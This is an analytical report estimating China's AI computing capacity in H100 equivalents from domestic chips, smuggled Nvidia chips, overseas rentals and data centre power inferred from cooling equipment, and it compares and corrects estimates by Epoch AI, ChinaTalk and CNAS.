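ChinaTalk's count is about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of this, from 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. ChinaTalk took the Huawei figures from Epoch AI. Nine other designers together sold about 1.2 million chips, almost as many as Huawei, but these were much slower and add only 204,000 H100e. The largest of the nine is T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, with 470,000 chips worth 70,500 H100e.

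The interval is wide partly because outsiders are unsure how fast the 910C is. Huawei has not published the chip's 8-bit speed, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed, as on most recent chips. That makes a 910C equivalent to 0.77 of an H100. If the chip ran no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit, it would be equivalent to only 0.40 of an H100, and the national count would fall to about 670,000 H100e.

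The count also depends on the speed chips deliver in practice. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Using 0.60 instead of 0.77 for Huawei's 910Cs lowers the count by about 109,000 H100e, to 795,000. McGuire later writes that the same finding makes the H100 60% better than the 910C, but the correct figure is 67%.

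Filings by listed chip designers allow much more precise estimates. Cambricon reported in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025, some of them cheap parts for small devices. Epoch AI estimated that there were about 7,200 of these parts by dividing the revenue from them by the previous year's price, leaving about 110,000 data-centre chips. Cambricon also reported that production rose by 409.84% to 127,673, which means it made about 25,000 chips in 2024. Adding these to the 110,000 gives 135,000, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 170,000. Older models and sales in early 2026 may explain the difference, or ChinaTalk's figure may be too high.

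Filings can also help identify who has the chips. One customer provided 79.1% of Cambricon's revenue in 2024. Many observers think it was ByteDance, which fits well with separate reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the 25,000 chips.

Share prospectuses from designers preparing to list will do little to improve the estimate of the total, though ChinaTalk hopes they will reveal more about revenue and shipments. ChinaTalk's figures for five of the smaller companies, Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren, add up to about 37,000 H100e. If the prospectuses showed that all five had sold twice as much, the total would rise by 4%. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the compute, and outsiders still depend on analysts for its figures.

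### The official 200,000

The US government's public estimate for Huawei is far lower. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Later accounts omit some of these details. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) says Huawei can make "just 200,000", and McGuire says the department asserted that China as a whole would make that many.

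Other estimates for 2025 are up to four times as high:

| Estimate by | Huawei chips in 2025 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer (capacity) | Bloomberg Law |
| Bloomberg | about 300,000 (910C only) | Epoch AI |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | TechNode |
| Bernstein | 700,000 (half of them 910Cs) | Epoch AI |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 (653,000 of them 910Cs) | Patel and colleagues |
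| IDC | about 812,000 (apparently 2025) | Tom's Hardware |

Epoch AI suggests that the official number may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which would explain much of the gap. A teardown described in Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* found foreign dies and memory in the 910C, so a count of all-Chinese chips would leave out at least some 910Cs. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made the dies for nearly all of them. If Epoch is right, Kessler could have been correct about what China could make unaided even though Huawei shipped four times as many. But his quoted remarks include no such limit, and officials may have assumed lower yields instead.

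The higher figures are better for estimating China's computing capacity in 2025, because a chip with a Taiwanese die does the same work as one with a Chinese die. Even if all 200,000 chips in the lower figure were 910Cs, they would equal only about 154,000 H100e, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 530,000 (90% interval 450,000 to 620,000). The lower figure may be more useful for later years, since the foreign dies and memory run out.

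Some of the disagreement comes from careless use of sources. In December 2025 McGuire called 800,000 chips "double the highest public estimates", three months after Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000. He also credited SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but their article gives nearly the same range for 2026. Dies are also easily confused with chips, which doubles the estimated output of a product that uses two dies per chip. Bloomberg's report that Huawei might produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, cited in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, could be misread this way.

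### Estimates for 2026

The forecasts for 2026 are just as far apart when converted to H100e. Patel and colleagues' 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs equal about 190,000 to 230,000 H100e, and the 600,000 910Cs in Bloomberg's report equal 460,000. McGuire's middle case, a million chips split equally between the 910C and the newer 950 series, is about 640,000, and his high case is double that. Lawfare wrote that 900,000 H200s would be roughly twice China's expected output, which implies about 450,000 for all Chinese makers together. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 880,000 for Huawei alone.

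The lowest forecast assumed that Huawei would keep building chips that need high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. But Huawei's 950PR probably uses slower memory, so high-bandwidth memory no longer limits how many of these chips Huawei can make, though it still limits the 950DT. The slower memory also means that the 950PR will serve users less well than its rated speed suggests.

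Other Chinese designers also plan to grow. Cambricon aims for 500,000 chips in 2026, more than four times its 2025 sales. SMIC makes chips for both Cambricon and Huawei, so an analyst who adds the two companies' targets may count some of the same factory capacity twice.

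## Estimating smuggled chips

Smugglers don't publish their revenue, so analysts can't divide it by a price to estimate chip numbers, as they do for the H20. The most detailed public estimate of smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 study of diversion and resale. It puts the total that entered China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

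ChinaTalk's counts of legal imports and Chinese-made chips total about 1.37 million H100e. If Epoch AI's middle figure is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI compute inside China. Their share would be 18% at the low end of the interval and 54% at the high end, where smuggling would be China's largest source of AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It estimated how many chips left the legal supply chain outside China (diversion) and how many were then sold or handed over to users inside China (resale). Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

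### Chips that left legal supply

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. The allegations cover a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | US indictment |
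| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Press reports of missing chips |
| Ten smaller cases | just under 30,000 | about 30,000 | Court cases and press reports |

The smallest case involves a college student and six chips. Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed, so only the 400 A100s that reached China belong in the count from one prosecution described by Fortune (2026). In that case, the authorities stopped a shipment of 50 H200s and another of ten supercomputers.

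A smuggling allegation may be wrong, and diverted chips may never have reached China. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company in Southeast Asia that passed servers on to China. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune. The indictment accounts for only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, but also says that "most of the servers" the Asian company ordered went there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of chips reached China.

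Grunewald gives a reason to doubt that the buyer, reportedly a Bangkok firm, kept the servers for itself. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

The evidence about Megaspeed is weaker, since it only concerns chips that an audit could not find, so Epoch AI allowed anything from zero to 50,000. It then discounted all the cases for inaccurate reporting, by a middle value of 20%, and scaled up the result for smuggling that nobody has detected:

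smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate

The middle values give a rough estimate. Three quarters of the Supermicro figure is 106,000 H100e, half of the Megaspeed figure is about 55,000, and the smaller cases add 30,000. The sum is 191,000, or 153,000 after the 20% discount. If investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all smuggling, the full amount is about 610,000. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws every uncertain input at random, and got a median of 530,000 with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

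### How much goes undetected

The detection rate matters far more than the other inputs:

| Detection rate | Multiplier | All alleged chips (H100e) | After the discounts above (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 4 | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Discounting the doubtful cases cuts the total by a little under half. Lowering the detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight. The totals at those two rates, 190,000 and 1.5 million, nearly match the ends of Epoch AI's diversion interval, so most of the interval's width could come from the guess about the detection rate.

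Epoch AI gives the guess a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in its main text, but 10% to 60% in a note. Either range could have produced the published result, because the other inputs vary too.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips, because that would require knowing the total. Epoch AI based its middle value partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The Supermicro indictment supports this, since one investigation uncovered $2.5 billion of alleged diversion. But there are few cases to reason from. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a government statement reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over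 suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Seizures would be a poor substitute for the detection rate because they leave out all the smuggling that investigators only reconstructed afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian customs officials have linked one network to seizures worth over $25 million across at least five cases. That is about 1,000 chips at $25,000 each, the average in two of Epoch AI's cases. Epoch AI thinks 280,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2025 alone.

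Outsiders also learn about more of a given year's smuggling as time passes. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that in October 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against a Californian businessman over more than $300 million of servers allegedly moved to China in 2023 and 2024. That would be around 12,000 chips at the same price. The case is not in Epoch AI's April table, so it adds to the observed count, but it doesn't necessarily raise the estimated total. At a detection rate of 25%, Epoch AI had already allowed for three undetected chips for every one detected, and these chips may have been among them.

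### Chips on sale in China

The resale estimate relies instead on what sellers disclose. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so sellers advertise and some talk to reporters. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year.

In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of export-controlled chips and contacted 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI estimated that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024. It widened the range to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters counted them. It assumed that each seller moved 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when US rules blocked the H20, because the Financial Times had reported that one seller moved almost $400 million worth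 of chips in that period.

The geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, or 120,000 chips in total. Some buyers probably bypass these sellers and arrange their own imports. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, which raises the estimate to about 146,000.

The volume per seller is the weakest part of the estimate. Its high end is nearly 60 times its low end, compared with four times for the number of sellers. Reporters heard of orders for 200 or 300 chips, and of one for 2,000, but they rarely learned how many chips a seller sold in a year. The estimate could be too high, because advertised stock may not exist and a chip that one broker sells to another could be counted twice. It could also be too low, because the largest dealers may have the least reason to speak to a journalist.

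Reporting by the Financial Times provides a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate. The newspaper reported sales of more than $1 billion over about three months in 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. A full year at that pace would total 176,000 H100e, well under half of Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for 2025. Because the newspaper's figure is a minimum, the comparison can't show that Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

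### Combining the two estimates

The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents and a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined it with the diversion estimate by taking a weighted average of random draws from each. The diversion estimate got more weight because indictments give specific quantities.

Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. Both estimates allow a small chance of extremely high totals, and averaging spreads the effect of those high draws across more of the results, which raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, because the two estimates rarely produce extreme draws at the same time. The narrower interval is justified if the two estimates have unrelated errors, but the estimates share some cases and the same conversion to H100e, so the interval is probably too narrow.

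That matters most at the low end of the range. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than the lower end of either estimate. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, its rounded figure for the alleged cases. Its own results don't support that much confidence, because the chance of a lower total is more than 5% under the combined estimate and larger under the diversion estimate.

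### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Epoch AI's figure is higher than the two earlier public estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure, added its own simulation for 2025, and estimated a total of 452,000 H100e.

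| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | none | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | none | 312,000 | 480,000 |

ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e. But by Epoch AI's reading of CNAS, about a third were probably the older A100s, which is why that column has only 103,000. This correction would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

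Much of the disagreement over 2025 is about which types of chip were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. If Epoch AI had used ChinaTalk's average of 1.44 H100e per chip, its figure for 2025 would be about 404,000, closing nearly half of the gap. Evidence for Epoch AI's assumption includes the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times's finding that the B200 was widely available. Epoch AI also relies on the missing Megaspeed chips, which may not be in China.

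The three estimates overlap, but they are far from independent. Epoch AI took its resale method and most of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's 2024 result directly. The Supermicro case influenced both of the later estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, when the case became public. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller moves, all three totals are wrong in the same direction.

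### Updating for Megaspeed

Since April 2026, most of the new information has concerned Megaspeed, which accounts for about 40% of the compute in Epoch AI's alleged smuggling cases. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 to rent out from data centres in Southeast Asia. Late in 2025, Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but could not find the other 50,000.

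Those chips could have been in storage. Mint (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that a US official visiting a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though Grunewald notes that it has not said how many it found in the warehouses. Nvidia sold Megaspeed the hardware, so it has an interest in finding it. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited have denied holding Megaspeed's servers.

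Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The US government has investigated it since 2024, and the official statement reported by Business Today announced no charges.

The outcome would change the rough calculation above. At a 25% detection rate, it gave about 610,000 H100e, assuming half of the missing chips were in China. The total falls to about 435,000 if none of them went there and rises to 790,000 if all of them did. Epoch AI's combined estimate would change less, because the resale half doesn't use Megaspeed.

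In November 2026 The Information reported a much larger quantity, saying that companies tied to one broker, a former Megaspeed executive, had moved at least 240,000 banned chips worth about $7.5 billion into China since 2023. Grunewald attributes the figure to two people who know the broker, and says it is unclear how much it overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases.

Mint's breakdown suggests the overlap is large. It lists $4.6 billion of chips through Megaspeed, which equals the value of all Megaspeed's known imports. It lists another $2 billion through Speedmatrix, a related company in Malaysia. If the 240,000 include every chip Megaspeed imported, they also include the 86,000 that Nvidia found outside China. Subtracting those leaves at most about 154,000. Mint says most were H100s and H200s, which count as one H100e each, so the compute would also be about 154,000 H100e.

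Replacing the Megaspeed entry with 154,000 and keeping the fourfold multiplier gives a total of about 930,000, which assumes that three more chips remain hidden for every chip in the new report. If the reported chips are instead among those Epoch AI had already counted as undetected, the total stays at 610,000 and the detection rate rises to 38%. The report is probably evidence both that smuggling was larger than Epoch AI's middle estimate and that outsiders now know about more of it. It gives no reason to go beyond 1.6 million.

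### Gaps in trade statistics

Exporting and importing countries both record the same trade, so comparing their customs records can help check for smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. Epoch AI maintains a database of AI chip imports built partly from such records. Chinese customs reportedly recorded about $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded about $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If these totals are right, Chinese records include about $3.2 billion of servers that Malaysian records don't.

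At the Supermicro case's price of about $17,700 per H100e, $3.2 billion would buy 180,000 H100e. That calculation treats every unmatched server as a smuggled AI server, and there are several innocent explanations for a gap:

- Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporters record the destination they know about. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it to China, Chinese customs may list it as Malaysian and Malaysian customs as an export to Singapore.
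- Many countries leave goods that only pass through their territory out of their export totals.
- Two customs offices may put the same machine in different categories, or record it in different years.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance. This adds a few per cent, so it can't explain a sixfold difference.

The country-of-origin explanation is plausible because Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the server maker Wiwynn began mass production there in 2023, and that Supermicro's new Malaysian plant can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month.

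Average prices would help distinguish between the explanations. In October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). That is about $400,000 each, many times the price of an ordinary server. If the machines in China's records cost a similar amount, most of them probably contain AI chips.

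Statistics on shipments to Malaysia are less informative. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But the customs category includes cheap laptops as well as AI servers, and many of the servers may have stayed in Malaysia, which has built large data centres.

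Malaysia's trade ministry, which has access to better records, said on 13 November 2026 that it was checking whether imported chips had since left the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The prime minister said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out. The ministry added that it had not cleared any company.

### Purchases in public records

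C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, looked for individual transactions instead. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average was $268,000 per shipment, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

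Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 implies about 140,000 smuggled chips in an average six months, 2,500 times the 56 that C4ADS found. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume". That is very likely correct, but the records don't show by how much. Private AI companies probably buy far more chips than universities do, but they don't have to publish their purchases.

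The findings are still useful because they identify buyers. Most of Epoch AI's evidence concerns exporters and dealers, who may exaggerate or fail to deliver. A university's purchase record is much stronger evidence that someone in China acquired the chip.

A rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre is stronger evidence still. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the rack's Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, said it had traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia that received the rack in late 2025. Gigabyte's statement is more credible because it had good reason to deny that the rack was its own. The find supports Epoch AI's assumption that Blackwell chips reach China, but one rack is little help in estimating how many, and it may have arrived after the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's count stops.

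## Rented computing abroad and data centres seen from outside

Chinese companies also use many chips that never enter China. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance is working with Aolani Cloud to install the 36,000 chips at a cost of over $2.5 billion. At 2.5 H100e each, they equal about 90,000 H100e. A count of chips by country would include all of them in Malaysia's total.

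Counting chips by owner can also mislead, because cloud companies rent out part of their chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing from them. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Grunewald explains that until the US rule of November 2026, this was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Tenants therefore had less to hide than smugglers, and some deals became public. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. It adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under five- to seven-year contracts.

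### Adding up the rentals

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could rent about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a 90% interval from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The ByteDance and Tencent deals come to about an eighth of that.

ChinaTalk gave each known overseas project a range of possible sizes and drew from those ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation. The biggest variable was a cluster that links ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Other ranges covered Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia. The range for a smaller company, INF Tech, could be narrow because its chip count was confirmed. For data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, ChinaTalk relied on tender documents and press reports. It then allowed for rentals that nobody has found:

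rented compute = known and reported capacity × multiplier for undiscovered access

The multiplier serves the same purpose as the detection rate in the smuggling estimates, and nobody has measured either. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer. ChinaTalk knows least about "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

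Some of the documents behind such a count are stronger evidence than others. A tender shows only that someone wanted computing. Carnegie counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services, but some may not have obtained it. A lease is better evidence, though it can fall through. In early November 2026, Oracle backed out of a deal to lease Tencent 100,000 chips, reportedly for five years, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

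In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated an upper limit. Chip companies sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing left 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier labs use left 11 million, and a closer look at smaller buyers lowered the figure to 9 million. China could be renting all of that only if no other cloud customer were using any of it.

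King's lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's median is about one and a half times as high. The two figures would agree if journalists had reported about two thirds of all rentals.

| Estimate | Date | Rented H100e | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | 37% |
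| King | May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | none given |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | about 1 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | about 1.2 million, in large clusters | about a fifth of the total |

Singh reports that the Institute for Progress projected remote access would provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts the amounts at 1 million of 4.6 million H100e in 2026 (22%) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027 (32%). In December, Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* gave the institute's estimate of the current share as "nearly a quarter". The 2027 forecast predates the new US rule, so it now describes what might have happened without the rule.

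ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November, but its estimate of the rented quantity did not fall. If most rented chips are in large clusters, 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of a total of about 6 million, which is more than double ChinaTalk's April total. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress therefore roughly agree on how much computing China rents and disagree mainly on how much it has at home.

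ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. If the 1.2 million includes those additions, only about 500,000 was in place at the start of the year, and some of the million that ChinaTalk counted in April was probably still under construction.

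### Training at a distance

In April, ChinaTalk also argued that Chinese companies probably couldn't use the rented chips for large-scale training "due to latency requirements". Latency is the delay in sending data. A reader objected in the comments that the distance between China and a foreign data centre doesn't prevent training, and that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

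Latency is little trouble for engineers in Beijing who train a model in a rented data centre in Johor. Chips constantly exchange results during a training run, but chips in one building in Johor are as close together as chips in one building in Inner Mongolia. The engineers only have to send instructions and read measurements, which a delay of a fraction of a second hardly affects. Latency would be a serious problem if a lab tried to combine chips in both places in a single run.

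Chinese labs also seem to have trained models this way. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, losing all overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. ChinaTalk's November estimate effectively drops the latency claim by counting rented clusters as a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models.

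### From cooling fans to chips

Computers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre gives a good idea of how much power the machines inside can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers work from there. They find a site through news, company announcements or satellite images, then look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation. They count the units and fans, measure them, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

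IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power also covers cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI normally assumes that it is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. An analyst who learns the facility power from a substation or a permit can therefore work back to the chips:

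chips = facility power ÷ facility overhead ÷ IT power per chip

Permits are a useful check. In the United States, operators need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these permits often list the number and power of the generators. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

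Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* covers a larger and more important site, a campus in Johor that probably serves Chinese tenants. The operator, DayOne, reported 50 megawatts for the first two buildings in Epoch AI's count. With an overhead of 1.4, that corresponds to 70 megawatts of facility power. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other IT equipment, which makes about 1.45 kilowatts:

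70 megawatts ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.45 kilowatts ≈ 34,000 H100s

This matches Epoch AI's published figure. If DayOne's 50 megawatts had meant facility power, the answer would be about 25,000.

Eight more buildings bring the campus to 473 megawatts of IT power and 584,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the campus uses B300s as well as H100s. Its figures imply about 1,300 H100e per megawatt in the newer buildings, compared with fewer than 700 in the H100 buildings. Epoch usually infers chip types from what a company was buying when a building opened, because a picture of the roof can't show them. If the newer buildings held H100s too, the campus total would be about 325,000 H100e.

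Epoch AI thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. For Nusajaya that means 338 to 662 megawatts, or 417,000 to 818,000 H100e if the chip types are right. The error could be larger at unfamiliar sites, since Epoch AI adjusted its cooling model to fit some of the same cases used to check it. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another once led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size.

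Estimates of when buildings will start running add another source of error. Four of the buildings looked mostly complete in April 2026. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity, so it counted them as running from 2 October. They account for 302,000 H100e, more than half of the campus's total. If ChinaTalk's November model uses the same figure, about a quarter of its estimate of the computing China rents in large clusters depends on that assumed schedule.

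Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips at Nusajaya as unknown. The best clue to the tenant is in DayOne's disclosures, cited by ChinaTalk. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", probably ByteDance. If the campus's computing is split the same way, about 400,000 H100e serve ByteDance. The remaining tenants may also be Chinese. Mistakes about them would affect the national estimate, because three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

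Knowing who the tenant is does not show how the computers are used. ByteDance could be training a language model in those buildings, running a chatbot or choosing videos for TikTok, and the cooling units would look the same. The machines may also be partly idle. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts average power use at 60 to 80% of capacity.

Leased power suggests a larger rented total than the chip counts do. ChinaTalk reports that SemiAnalysis had expected China's big cloud companies to double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies that they already lease almost 2 gigawatts. At Nusajaya's average power per H100e, 2 gigawatts would support about 2.5 million H100e, or 1.8 million if the leases are measured in facility power. Some of the leased buildings are probably unfinished, and others may hold ordinary servers, so these figures are better read as an upper limit.

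### Data centres inside China

Researchers have applied the same method to a few sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100e, which Epoch AI expects to grow to 351 megawatts and 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. An analyst who instead assumed B300s, at Nusajaya's 1,300 H100e per megawatt, would get about 221,000 H100e for the current site, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, so their type is much easier to guess than at a site with an unknown owner.

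Very few Chinese sites have been studied this way. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that uses Epoch AI's data, had three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes the small number to what people can verify from open sources. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a research institute linked to the Chinese government that counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. Many of those could be small or may never have been built.

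Strider identified more than 750 exaFLOP per second of projected capacity. The official total for the end of 2025 was 1,590, so Strider probably missed much of the capacity, unless the two figures count different kinds of operation.

Outsiders have less evidence about data centres in China than about those in the United States. American local authorities often publish permits online, which many other governments don't do. Chinese operators also tend to put substations inside plain rectangular buildings, which makes them harder to recognise from above. Power overhead may be easier to guess, because Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* reports that large new Chinese data centres must keep it to 1.25 or less. Using 1.25 instead of Epoch AI's usual 1.4 raises the estimated number of chips for a given facility power by 12%, though a site may not meet the requirement.

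Incomplete data can understate China's computing capacity relative to that of the United States. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* adds up the AI clusters in Epoch AI's data and gets 359 exaFLOP per second for China in July 2025, against 1,401 for the United States. It calls the Chinese figure a lower bound because it includes only verified systems and because China's computing infrastructure is opaque in general. The official Chinese total five months later was more than four times as high.

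The trend is unreliable too. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the Chinese figure rose by 3% and the American one by 52%. Researchers were finding fewer Chinese clusters; the companies probably hadn't stopped building. The Federal Reserve's data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but that global rate is a poor correction for China, because dividing China's 359 by it gives 1,800 to 3,600, which is above even the official total.

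### The Bangkok servers

Power can also test a claim about where chips are. Three rough calculations support Grunewald's figure of more than 100 megawatts for the $2.5 billion of servers that a Bangkok firm reportedly received in the Supermicro case:

| Starting point | IT power | Facility power at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's average of $26 billion of servers and networking per gigawatt | 96 megawatts | 135 megawatts |
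| Epoch AI's count of about 80,000 chips in the case, if all were H100s | 116 megawatts | 163 megawatts |
| ByteDance's 36,000 B200s, which cost a similar amount, at 1.2 kilowatts each plus overheads | 75 megawatts | 105 megawatts |

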